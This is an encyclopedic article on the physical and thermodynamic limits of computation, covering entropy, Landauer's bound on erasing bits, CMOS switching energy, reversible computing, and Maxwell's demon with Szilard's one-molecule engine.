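# Physical and thermodynamic limits on computation

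## Energy, entropy and bits

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics place on any machine that stores or processes information, whatever it is made of. A computer must store each number as an arrangement of matter, such as the charge on a capacitor or the direction of a magnet, and must change that arrangement to compute. Changing it takes energy and time, the arrangement takes up space, and the random motion of molecules disturbs it. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked what ultimately stops circuits from getting faster and more compact. Practical devices then gave off many orders of magnitude more heat than the minimum he calculated, and they still do, though the gap has narrowed. Gurses (2026), in *Information Technologies at the Fundamental Physical Limits*, describes a century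 of work on integrated circuits as a drive toward bounds that increasingly constrain further improvement.

The study of physical limits on computation draws on two older theories: thermodynamics, which deals with heat and work and grew out of the study of steam engines, and information theory, which deals with messages and grew out of telegraphy and telephony. Both define a quantity called entropy. In a physical memory, the two entropies are the same quantity in different units, and most of the subject depends on this fact.

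### Heat, work and the second law

Energy enters or leaves a device as work or heat. Work is energy transferred in an orderly form, such as by a push or by a battery driving a current. Heat is energy that passes from one body to another as disordered molecular motion, and on its own it flows from the body at higher temperature to the one at lower temperature. Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy is conserved, so W = ΔE + Q, where W is the work put into a device, Q is the heat it gives off and ΔE is the change in its own energy. A computer that returns to its starting state has ΔE = 0, so all the work put into it has come out as heat. A processor that draws 500 watts therefore gives off about 500 watts of heat.

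The heat flows into the surroundings, which physicists idealise as a heat bath, so large that it takes in heat without getting warmer. The air in a room can serve as one, as can the water around a microscopic bead. Heat Q flowing into a bath at absolute temperature T raises the bath's entropy by Q/T. For now, entropy can be taken as a measure of disorder, meaning how many microscopic arrangements a body might be in given what one knows about it from outside.

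The second law then puts a floor under the heat. If ΔS is the change in the device's own entropy,

ΔS + Q/T ≥ 0.

A device in contact with a heat bath at temperature T can lose entropy only by releasing heat of at least T times the entropy lost. No machine running in a cycle can therefore turn heat from a single bath into work, so a ship could not run on heat from the sea alone. The entropy production is the change in the device's entropy plus the heat released divided by T. In the teaching review *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, Sagawa (2017) proves that the entropy production is zero exactly when a process is thermodynamically reversible, meaning that it can be undone without leaving a trace on the outside world.

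Reversible processes are an ideal that, under reasonable assumptions, would take infinitely long, because the device must stay in equilibrium with the bath at every step. A slow process can still be irreversible. In Sagawa's example, a partition confines gas to one side of a box. However slowly one slides the partition out, the gas rushes into the empty half, and getting it back takes work. In very small systems, the second law also holds only on average. A single run may by chance release less heat than the law requires, so statements about the heat released in handling one bit refer to the mean over many runs.

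### The size of thermal energy

Molecules at any temperature above absolute zero keep moving, and the typical energy of that motion is kT, the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k. NIST's *Kelvin* gives k as 1.380649 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, a value made exact by the redefinition of the kelvin approved in 2018. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. A one-watt bulb gives off about 240 billion billion times that much energy every second.

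A handier unit for electronics is the electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. At 300 K, kT is 0.0259 electronvolts, so an electron gains one kT in crossing about 26 millivolts, which engineers call the thermal voltage. A chip that runs at roughly one volt operates at about forty times the thermal voltage.

Individual particles can have much more or less than the typical thermal energy. Air molecules at room temperature travel at about 500 metres per second on average, but NIST notes that some move at 223 and others at 717. The average energy also depends on how many ways a particle can move. A gas molecule, which can travel in three dimensions, has an average kinetic energy of 3/2 kT. For computing, kT is the right yardstick because it measures the noise. Landauer observed that a device that carries a bit must have at least one part that can vary, that this part has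 about kT of thermal energy, and that any signal that sets it must supply at least this much energy to override the noise. As he noted, this argument does not show that the signal's energy must end up as heat. The energy might instead be recovered.

### A ball in two wells

The standard model of a physical bit, which Landauer used and nearly everyone since has kept, is a ball in a landscape with two wells separated by a hill. The ball represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. Molecules in the surrounding heat bath knock the ball around inside its well, and occasionally a series of knocks may carry it over the hill and change the stored value. The height of the hill is the energy barrier, which must be much larger than kT for the memory to last.

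The ball's exact position inside its well carries no data. Sagawa therefore separates the value of the bit from the internal state of the device, which is everything about the ball that can vary while the value stays the same. The distinction matters when calculating entropy changes because the second law applies to the total entropy, which includes both.

Some real memories closely resemble the ball in two wells. Landauer gave the examples of ferrites and thin magnetic films, in which the direction of magnetisation corresponds to the ball's position. Punched cards and handwriting work differently. Ink, for example, has no barrier holding it in place, and the record survives only because ink diffuses so slowly. Electronic flip-flops are circuits that latch into one of two stable states, like the ball, but they consume power for as long as they hold a value. Present computers use two main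 kinds of working memory. *Dynamic* memory stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing, while *static* memory, a descendant of the flip-flop, draws power continuously to keep its state. The ball in two wells is the best case because it holds a bit without using energy, so a limit worked out for it is a limit on what good engineering could hope to achieve.

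### From Shannon's entropy to the entropy of a memory

How much information does the ball hold? Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of the uncertainty in a set of possible outcomes and asked three things of it. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes it should grow with their number. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Only one formula meets all three, up to a choice of unit:

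H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the outcomes and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word that Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. The name now does double duty, for the unit of entropy and for the physical thing that stores a 0 or a 1, and the two can come apart.

A fair bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each outcome contributes ½ × 1, so H = 1 bit. If a bit is 1 nine times in ten, the likely outcome contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the unlikely one 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, so H = 0.469 bits. The ball and the wells are the same in both cases, but the biased ball holds less than half as much information because one could usually guess where it is. A ball whose position is known for certain has zero entropy.

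The fraction measures how far a long string of biased bits can be compressed. A string of 1,000 such bits could be any of 2^1000 sequences, but Shannon showed that for long strings nearly all the probability falls on a far smaller set, here roughly 2^469 sequences. A good code could therefore compress the string to about 469 fair bits.

Thermodynamic entropy, in the form that Boltzmann and Gibbs gave it in the nineteenth century, is S = −k Σ p ln p, summed over the microscopic states of a body. Apart from the constant k and the natural logarithm this is Shannon's formula, and since ln p = ln 2 × log₂ p, the conversion is

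S = k ln 2 × H.

One bit of Shannon entropy is thus 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin of thermodynamic entropy, and the biased bit has 4.49 × 10^-24. These figures include only the part of the memory's entropy that comes from the stored value. The ball's jitter inside its well adds more, but the amount is the same in either well if the two wells have the same shape.

The similarity between the formulas does not prove that a memory's entropy is physically real in the sense the second law needs. If two wells are equally deep, a ball with a 90% chance of being in the left one is out of equilibrium; given enough time, that chance would fall to 50%. Some physicists have doubted that the formula applies to such systems, chiefly because the same expression, computed for a completely isolated system, never changes. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon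 form* (Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer, 2017) reports an experimental test. The ball was a silica bead about a micrometre across, in water. A computer created virtual wells by repeatedly measuring the bead's position and applying electrically the force that real wells would have exerted. The experimenters set the probability that the bead started on the left, slowly reshaped the wells so that it always finished on the right, and measured the average work. If Shannon's formula gives the true entropy, the least possible work is kT ln 2 × H. For a bead that started on the left one time in three, the prediction is 0.64 kT, and the measurements, extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, gave 0.58 ± 0.07 kT. A second procedure covered every probability from zero to one, and the results followed Shannon's curve with no adjustable parameters. The experiment does not answer the theoretical objection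 about isolated systems, but a bit in a computer is never isolated, and the formula works for a two-well memory in contact with a heat bath.

Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value regardless of its previous value. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, erasing it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. This minimum is called the Landauer bound.

### What a transistor does, and what a FLOP is

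Nearly all present chips use CMOS, in which a bit is a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0, on the small capacitance C of wires and the inputs of other transistors. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage controls whether current flows. The simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, has two transistors. One connects the output to the power supply at voltage V, the other connects it to ground, and only one is on at a time.

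*Freely scalable and reconfigurable optical hardware for deep learning* (2020) describes where the energy goes in one cycle. When the output goes from 0 to 1, the upper switch closes and charge flows in from the supply, which delivers CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the capacitance, and the other half becomes heat in the switch's resistance. When the output goes back to 0, the lower switch closes, the charge drains to ground, and the stored half also becomes heat, so no energy returns to the supply.

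Computer circuits use energies that are large compared with thermal energy, kT. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (Chen and Limmer, 2026) models a very small memory capacitor that stores ten electrons for every 26 millivolts. Charged to about one volt, it would hold some 400 electrons, and its energy, ½CV², would be 8,000 kT. Gates in present chips use even more energy. Most comparisons in this subject involve similarly large gaps, so it is convenient to state them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 8,000 kT is nearly four orders of magnitude larger than kT, and a joule is more than twenty orders of magnitude larger.

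Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP might be the multiplication of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOPs measure the size of a calculation, FLOPs per second a machine's speed, and FLOPs per joule its efficiency. A FLOP is not a natural physical unit, because the amount of switching it requires depends on the precision of the numbers and on the circuit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a pared-down multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier of the same design would need about sixteen times as many transistors. Ho et al. count about 148,000 transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, though many of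 those transistors do other jobs. Converting a bound per bit into a bound per FLOP requires an estimate of this kind, which is usually less certain than the bound per bit.

### Limits of physics and limits of a technology

People use "the limits of computing" to mean quite different things. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) sorts these limits into levels, from fundamental limits through those of materials, devices and circuits to those of whole systems. Two levels are enough for most purposes.

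| What the limit concerns | From the laws of physics | From present technology |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | The second law sets a least heat for erasing information | CMOS turns the charge of each bit into heat, and long wires add to that charge |
| Reliability | Thermal fluctuations can flip any bit, and do so more often when the barrier is low | Transistors a few atoms thick in places differ from one another and leak |
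| Speed | Energy caps how fast a system can change state; no signal outruns light | The difficulty of removing heat holds clocks to a few gigahertz |
| Storage | Energy and volume cap the number of distinguishable states | Memory cells need room for capacitors, transistors and wiring |
| Size | Matter comes in atoms, and enough of it in one place collapses under gravity | Optical printing and thin insulating layers restrict how small a transistor can be |

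The entries in the middle column differ in strength. Some are extremely remote from current practice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how one might detect alien technology, lists the quantum bounds on storage and processing as limits on any civilisation. Other entries already constrain ordinary design. Ho and colleagues point out that light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz, so a processor cannot spread out much if its parts are to stay in step. For reliability, physics fixes how often a barrier of a given height will fail, but how many failures are tolerable depends on what the machine is for.

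Engineers can sometimes get around a limit based on correct physics because it also relies on a false assumption. Diffraction seemed to rule out printing features smaller than about 69 nanometres with the 193-nanometre lasers that chip makers use. As Markov recounts, manufacturers used those same lasers to print transistors of the 45-, 22- and 14-nanometre generations, partly by distorting the masks to compensate for the blurring. The supposed limit had assumed that a mask must look like its image. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. The industry's roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but the chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

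The ½CV² loss in CMOS is a limit of technology in this sense, because it comes from connecting a capacitor abruptly to a supply at full voltage. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss falls to 2RC/t of its usual value, where R is the resistance of the switch (*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, 2026). A rise lasting a hundred times RC would cut the heat fifty-fold, but the circuit would run more slowly and need a power supply that can ramp up and down efficiently.

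Ho and colleagues combine a general thermal limit with assumptions specific to CMOS. They start from thermal energy, add a margin for reliability and the energy needed to charge wires, and estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 processors. The thermal part would hold for any machine that dissipates the energy of its bits. The figures for wires and transistor counts apply only to CMOS and are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The estimate deliberately excludes chips that recover their charge.

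## Landauer's principle and how it is derived

Physicists used the figure of kT ln 2 before Landauer, but they applied it to too many operations. In a 1949 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann said that a computer at temperature T must dissipate at least kT ln 2 "per elementary act of information", including every decision between two alternatives and every transmission of one unit of information. Bennett (1982) quotes the remark in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* as typical of early thinking.

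In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) recalled why the idea had seemed natural. A signal needs about kT of energy to override thermal noise, and in casual blackboard discussions people confused the energy a step involves with the energy it turns into heat. They also wrongly believed that sending a bit along a line always dissipates kT ln 2 and that every measurement dissipates energy. Landauer did not blame von Neumann, who he thought could have answered the question properly and perhaps did. Arthur Burks published the lecture only in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death and five years after Landauer's paper.

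Landauer's 1961 claim covers only logically irreversible operations, whose input cannot be worked out from their output. An AND gate is logically irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer argued that every such operation must release heat, typically about kT, however slowly the machine runs. For resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, he put the minimum at 0.6931 kT, which is the Landauer bound. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives this as 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. Landauer set no such minimum for operations that discard no information, such as flipping a bit. He thought no useful computer could work with those operations alone, but Bennett later proved that one could.

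### Why one force cannot reset both values

Landauer's main example was an operation he called RESTORE TO ONE, which leaves the ball of the two-well memory in the right-hand well wherever it started. If one knows that the ball is on the right, one can leave it alone. If one knows that it is on the left, one can push it up the hill and then hold it back on the way down, recovering the energy used in the climb. Neither routine has to dissipate any energy. But a computer's wiring normally applies the same forces to a 0 as to a 1, so it cannot choose the routine to suit the data.

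Without friction, no single force, even one that varies in time, can bring the ball to rest on the right from either starting point. If one could, the reversed motion would also obey the laws of mechanics, and a ball starting at rest on the right would sometimes end up on the left and sometimes on the right under the same force. This is impossible because mechanics is deterministic. With friction, a strong, slow push can carry the ball to the right from either well, and the damping then lets it settle. Some energy must therefore leave the ball as heat. This argument does not establish how much, so Landauer turned to entropy to find the amount.

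### From a fall in entropy to a release of heat

The essay *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* follows the memory's entropy through an erasure, counting both the k ln 2 × H of the stored value and the share that comes from the ball's jitter inside its well. At the start the bit is fair, so H = 1. The operator lowers the barrier until the ball wanders between the wells, tilts the landscape so that the ball settles on the right, raises the barrier and takes the tilt away. Now the ball is certainly on the right, so H = 0. The landscape has its old shape and the wells are alike, so the jitter contributes as much as it did before. The memory's entropy has changed by

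ΔS = −k ln 2.

By the second law, ΔS + Q/T cannot be negative. The entropy of the surroundings, which rises by Q/T, must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, and so

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The ball has the same average energy before and after the erasure, so the process requires at least kT ln 2 of work on average.

Landauer reached the same figure by counting states. For every physical state of the device that represents a 0, there is a very similar one that represents a 1. A device that must be in the 1 state therefore has half as many states open to it as a device that could be in either, and halving the number of states lowers the entropy by k ln 2. Landauer also considered whether, after the reset, a ball that was on the right all along might still differ slightly from one that had to cross the hill, in which case the two histories would not really have merged. He granted that such differences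 could last for a while, but they cannot build up from one cycle to the next, or the machine's 1s would grow more and more unlike each other. The histories must therefore merge eventually, and heat is released when they do.

Neither version needs the bit to be fair or the operation to be an erasure. As long as the jitter contributes equally before and after,

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × (H_before − H_after).

The second law has a basis in mechanics. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that a computer together with its power supply and surroundings obeys reversible laws of motion, which conserve entropy when one tracks every detail. If the part of the machine that holds the data loses entropy, the rest of the system must gain at least as much. The gain usually takes the form of heat, but a machine could also export entropy by scrambling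 the arrangement of other matter nearby. Landauer's principle is therefore strictly about entropy, and it becomes a bound on heat when the entropy goes into a heat bath.

Physicists now usually write the result as an equation:

entropy production = Q/T − (S_before − S_after) ≥ 0,

where S is the entropy of the device. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, build their theory of circuits on it. The bracket, which they call the Landauer cost, depends only on which function the device computes and how likely each input is. The heat Q depends on how engineers built the device. With the function and the inputs fixed, reducing the heat and reducing the entropy production are the same task.

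### A quantum derivation without the second law

The derivation so far assumes the second law, which some critics consider a weakness. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *An improved Landauer Principle with finite-size corrections*, start from quantum mechanics and make four assumptions: the process involves only a system and a reservoir, so nothing else can absorb entropy; the reservoir starts in a thermal state at temperature T; the system and reservoir start out uncorrelated; and the two together evolve reversibly, as an isolated quantum system does. If one of these assumptions fails, a process can release less heat than the bound requires. For example, a reservoir that already held a perfect record of the system's state could help reset the system without releasing any heat.

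From the four assumptions Reeb and Wolf prove an equality:

Q/kT = L + I + D.

Here L is the entropy the system loses, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). The term I measures the correlations the process leaves between system and reservoir, and D measures how far the process pushes the reservoir from its thermal state. Neither I nor D can be negative, so Q is at least kT × L, which is Landauer's bound.

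The equality also shows that a finite reservoir always costs something extra, because taking in heat disturbs it. For a reservoir with d distinguishable states, Reeb and Wolf find that

Q/kT ≥ L + 2L²/(ln²(d − 1) + 4)

whenever the system does not gain entropy. Take a reservoir of ten two-state particles, which has 1,024 states. Removing one bit of entropy with its help releases at least 2.7% more heat than kT ln 2. With a thousand such particles the excess in the formula falls to about three parts in a million, and for the air in a room it is far too small to matter.

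### Gates and biased bits

The general bound gives the minimum average heat that a logic gate must release. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the two inputs are independent and fair, the four possible pairs are equally likely, so the inputs have 2 bits of entropy. The output is 0 with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼, so its entropy is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2 = 0.811 bits. A gate that keeps only the output therefore loses 2 − 0.811 = 1.189 bits, and at 300 K it must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat on average.

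| Operation | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Least average heat at 300 K (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair bit (NOT) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy a fair bit onto a blank one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erase a fair bit | 1 | 0 | 2.87 × 10^-21 |
| Erase a bit that is 1 nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0 | 1.35 × 10^-21 |
| AND of two fair bits, keeping only the output | 2 | 0.811 | 3.41 × 10^-21 |
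| XOR of two fair bits (1 if they differ), keeping only the output | 2 | 1 | 2.87 × 10^-21 |
| XOR of two fair bits, keeping one input as well | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Von Neumann's supposition and Landauer's principle disagree about the operations with a zero in the last column. Copying a bit onto a blank one transmits information, and flipping a bit is an elementary logical act, but neither has to release any heat. XOR need not release heat either if the gate also keeps one input, because the output and that input together determine the other input.

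AND discards more information than XOR because its output is more predictable. Erasing the AND output later discards the remaining 0.811 bits, which brings the total to 2 bits, the same as erasing both inputs directly.

The bound is an average over inputs, and the heat for a particular input can be well above or below it. Condon and colleagues show that a gate with no entropy production must on average release log₂(q/p) units of kT ln 2 for each input, where p is the probability of that input and q is the probability of the output it produces. For an AND gate with equally likely inputs, this gives 1.585 units for each of the three pairs that produce a 0. The pair 1, 1 releases none, because it is the only pair that produces a 1. The average over all four pairs is three quarters of 1.585, which is again 1.189 units.

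In 1961, Landauer analyzed a similar case, a three-bit machine that overwrites two of its bits with the third and the third with the AND of the other two. This maps eight equally likely states onto four. He gave the minimum heat as 1.18 kT, but 1.18 is the entropy loss in bits, truncated to two decimal places. Multiplying by ln 2 gives the correct minimum of 0.82 kT.

### Squeezing a single particle

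A second example, used by Condon and colleagues, is a cylinder that contains one particle and is in contact with a heat bath. The bit is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half. A piston pushes down from the top until the particle is confined to the bottom half. This erases the bit, because it is now 0 wherever the particle started.

A gas of one particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, and adding up pressure times change in volume from V to V/2 gives kT ln 2 of work. If the piston moves slowly enough, the erasure takes no more work than this, and the same amount of heat flows into the bath. If the piston then rises just as slowly, the particle pushes it up, doing kT ln 2 of work and drawing that much heat back out of the bath. At the end the particle is equally likely to be in either half, the bath has its heat back, the operator has the work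 back, and no entropy has been produced at any point.

The piston has therefore carried out a logically irreversible operation in a thermodynamically reversible way. Raising it again restores the bit's old probabilities but not its old value. Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, distinguishes logical reversibility, which concerns only the stored values, from thermodynamic reversibility, which concerns the total entropy of device and bath. Sagawa shows that a machine can carry out any logically irreversible computation without producing entropy in the limit of infinitely slow operation.

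Logically reversible operations are commonly thermodynamically irreversible. A CMOS inverter, for example, flips a bit, which is logically reversible, but it dissipates thousands of kT as heat when it charges and discharges its wires. Landauer wrote in 1961 that logical irreversibility implies physical irreversibility. This is too strong as a claim about entropy production, but his lower bound on the heat still holds.

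### When the heat is a loss

Slowly erasing a random bit raises the entropy of the bath by k ln 2 and lowers that of the memory by the same amount. The heat released is not necessarily a loss, because the blank memory can be used to do work. Bennett (1982) compares a tape full of zeros to a compressed gas, which can do work as it expands. A tape of N zeros could do N × kT ln 2 of work as its bits became random, which in principle equals the work needed to blank it. A terabyte of zeros at 300 K would yield only about 2.3 × 10^-8 joules.

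The entropy changes do not balance if the bit was not random. Suppose the ball is known to be on the left and the operator runs the standard erasure anyway. When the barrier comes down, the ball spreads over both wells, and its entropy rises by k ln 2 without its doing any work. Tilting the landscape then confines it to one well, which takes kT ln 2 of work. The memory starts and ends with a definite value, so its entropy does not fall to offset the k ln 2 that the bath gains. Bennett compares this to letting a gas rush into an empty vessel and then compressing it back to its original volume.

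This case is consistent with the bound, because the minimum heat for erasing a known bit is zero and the operator has generated more than that. To avoid generating heat, the operator must use the knowledge, for instance by doing nothing to a bit that already has the standard value. Landauer made the same point about any data that are less than fully random. One can save heat only by tailoring the reset to what one knows about the input.

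Bits can also count as known when they look random. The binary digits of pi seem random, but a short program generates them. Bennett notes that a reversible computer could therefore turn a tape of them into a tape of zeros with arbitrarily little heat per digit. No simple apparatus could do the same for a tape recorded from coin tosses.

The same issue arises with copies of a bit. Condon and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob, far apart, hold copies of one random bit, and that Alice resets hers. Together, the two bits have one bit of entropy both before and after the reset, and the joint operation is logically reversible because Bob's copy keeps the original value. But Alice cannot consult Bob's copy, so she has to treat her bit as random and release at least kT ln 2 of heat, all of which counts as entropy production. If the copies were side by side, she could subtract Bob's bit from hers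 to get zero, with no minimum heat release.

Living cells, like Alice, erase a copy without using the original. An enzyme copies RNA from DNA, and other enzymes later break down the RNA without reference to the DNA. Since each position in the RNA could have held any of four letters, this wastes about kT ln 4, or 1.4 kT, per letter even at the slowest speed. A cell could avoid the waste by taking each strand back to the DNA and undoing the copying step by step, but it would gain little, because it already uses around 20 kT per letter to make the RNA quickly and accurately.

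Ordinary computers are in a similar position because their programs are deterministic. The input fixes every intermediate result, so those results add no entropy while the machine still holds the input. A circuit that overwrites one of them nevertheless treats it as an unknown bit. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, argues that the principle is really about this kind of loss. Moving a random bit into the surroundings need not raise the total entropy if the bit is uncorrelated with others, but moving a correlated bit does, because the surroundings scramble it and the correlation is lost. This version is narrower than the usual statement, which covers all the heat, recoverable or not, but it identifies the part of the heat that an engineer could hope to avoid by arranging the computation differently.

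### A memory with unequal wells

Landauer set aside memories in which the 0 and 1 states have different entropies, saying that they need harder arguments but lead to similar conclusions. Dividing the entropy into two parts makes this case manageable. If the well for 0 is four times as wide as the well for 1, and both have flat floors, a ball in the wide well has 2k ln 2 more entropy from its position than a ball in the narrow one.

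Resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to 0 reduces the entropy of the stored value by k ln 2. Half the time, the ball also moves from the narrow well to the wide one and gains 2k ln 2 of entropy, so the average gain is k ln 2. The two changes cancel, so the memory's total entropy stays the same and the minimum heat for the erasure is zero.

When the computer uses the memory again, writing a 0 requires no work because the ball is already in the wide well. Writing a 1 means squeezing the ball into a quarter of the space, which releases at least 2kT ln 2 of heat. If half the new values are 1s, the minimum average is kT ln 2 per bit, exactly the heat that the erasure seemed to avoid. If the memory is instead reset to the narrow well, the erasure releases at least 2kT ln 2, and writing can absorb an average of kT ln 2 per bit from the bath. Over a full cycle of writing and erasing,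 the bound is the same as for equal wells.

If the wells have unequal depths, the ball's energy changes during the reset, so the work no longer equals the heat. A ball that drops from a high well to a low one can supply part or all of the energy needed to erase the bit, but lifting it into the high well when the bit was written required work.

### A computer in a refrigerator

The bound is proportional to the temperature of the reservoir that receives the heat, as Reeb and Wolf stress, and the memory itself need not have a temperature. Cooling the reservoir therefore lowers the bound. At 3 K, erasing a fair bit need release only 2.87 × 10^-23 joules, a hundredth of the figure at 300 K. But if the computer stands in a warm room, a refrigerator must keep pumping heat out of the reservoir to keep it cold.

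Let the cold reservoir be at temperature T_c and the room at T_h. Erasing one fair bit releases heat Q_c of at least kT_c ln 2 into the cold reservoir. The refrigerator removes this heat, adds its own work W, and delivers Q_h = Q_c + W to the room. It runs in a cycle, so its own entropy does not change, and by the second law the entropy it delivers to the room cannot be less than the entropy it takes from the cold side:

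Q_h/T_h ≥ Q_c/T_c.

Therefore

Q_h ≥ Q_c × T_h/T_c ≥ kT_h ln 2.

Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, or the minimum heat released into the room. At 3 K, the erasure itself takes 2.87 × 10^-23 joules. An ideal refrigerator in a 300 K room needs 99 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, which brings the total to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the same as without cooling. Real refrigerators need more work.

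Cooling can still reduce the total energy use of a device that dissipates far more than the bound, if its dissipation falls by a larger factor than its temperature. In the example, the chip's own heat would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reduce the total. The bound itself falls only if the heat finally ends up somewhere colder. A machine in deep space that radiated its heat to a sky at 2.7 K would need no refrigerator to reach that temperature, and its bound would be about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit.

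## Maxwell's demon and the dispute over the proof

The usual derivation of the Landauer bound assumes the second law of thermodynamics. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that could break this law. The demon guards a door between two vessels of gas at the same temperature and lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones the other way. One vessel heats up and the other cools down without any work being done, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. Everyone in the present debate expects such a demon to fail, but they disagree about why it must and whether the reason has anything to do with information.

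### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to handling a single molecule in a cylinder in contact with a heat bath. One cycle has four steps.

1. The molecule roams the whole cylinder. The demon slides in a partition at the middle, which takes no work and traps the molecule on one side or the other with equal probability.
2. The demon finds out which side the molecule is on.
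3. The demon brings a piston up to the partition from the empty side, removes the partition, and lets the molecule push the piston slowly back to the end. As the gas expands to twice its volume it does kT ln 2 of work and draws the same amount of heat from the bath.
4. The molecule has the whole cylinder again, and the cycle can restart.

At 300 K, an output of one watt would take about 3.5 × 10^20 cycles per second. The second law allows a small system to gain work occasionally by chance, but this engine would gain work on every cycle. Unless operating the demon requires work or produces entropy that these steps leave out, the second law is false.

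### Where the demon pays

Marian Smoluchowski gave one answer in 1912, before Szilard wrote. He replaced the demon with a trapdoor on a weak spring, which molecules can push open from the left but not from the right. *Waiting for Landauer* (Norton, 2011) explains that a door light enough for one molecule to open has thermal energy of its own, so it flaps wildly and lets molecules through in both directions. This demon fails because of thermal fluctuations, and explaining the failure does not require the concept of information.

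Szilard assumed that the second law holds and calculated how much entropy the demon must therefore produce. Most readers thought he attributed this entropy to step 2, the measurement, although Bennett notes that in the detailed mathematics at the end of Szilard's paper it comes from resetting the demon's memory. In the 1950s, Léon Brillouin argued that measurement must produce entropy. He reasoned that thermal radiation fills a cylinder at uniform temperature, so the demon cannot pick out the molecule without a lamp whose photons are distinguishable from that radiation, and that producing and absorbing such a photon creates more entropy than the demon can remove.

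Bennett replied that a demon does not need a lamp. Recording the molecule's position in a blank memory is copying a bit, which in principle need not release heat. But the memory then holds a random bit, which the demon must erase before the next cycle. Erasing it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which cancels the gain. A demon with a long blank tape could put off erasure until the tape was full, but it would gain no more work than the blank tape could have supplied without it.

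In 2009 Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda showed that only the total cost of measurement and erasure has a fixed minimum:

W_measure + W_erase ≥ kT × I,

where I is the information, in nats, that the memory gains about the molecule. For a perfect measurement I is ln 2. The design of the memory determines how the cost divides. If its two wells are alike, measurement can be free and erasure costs kT ln 2. If the well for 0 is four times as wide as the well for 1, erasure can be free, and measurement, which writes the new value, costs kT ln 2 on average. A careless demon pays less and earns less. If its readings are wrong one time in ten, each carries 0.531 bits, so the least total cost falls to 0.37 kT, and so does the most work it can extract.

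Bennett's answer is therefore right for a memory with equal wells but not for every memory. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) returns to the older view that measurement carries the entropy cost. The amount of heat is the same whether it is attributed to measurement or to erasure.

### Earman and Norton's dilemma

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, object to all the answers based on information. They treat the demon as a physical system and ask whether the demon and the gas together obey the second law. If one assumes that they do, the demon fails by assumption, and a principle about information adds nothing to the explanation. If one does not assume it, someone must show, without using the second law, that handling information produces entropy, and Earman and Norton find no adequate argument for this. They call the two options "sound"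 and "profound".

Brillouin's reasoning illustrates the sound option. He held that gaining information about a system produces an amount of entropy at least equal to the information gained. Since he had defined information as a reduction in entropy, this rule amounts to the second law with one term renamed.

The profound option has trouble with devices that have no memory to erase. Earman and Norton cite a model that Skordos published in 1993, in which disks move about on either side of a membrane. The motion conserves energy and is reversible, yet the disks accumulate on one side, and the difference in density could drive an engine. No rule about memory excludes this device, because it has none. As far as anyone knows, it is excluded because real forces obey Hamiltonian mechanics, under which a set of possible states always keeps the same total volume as it evolves, and the membrane's dynamics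 do not preserve that volume. But the conservation of volume already explains most of why the second law cannot be violated, so an appeal to information adds little.

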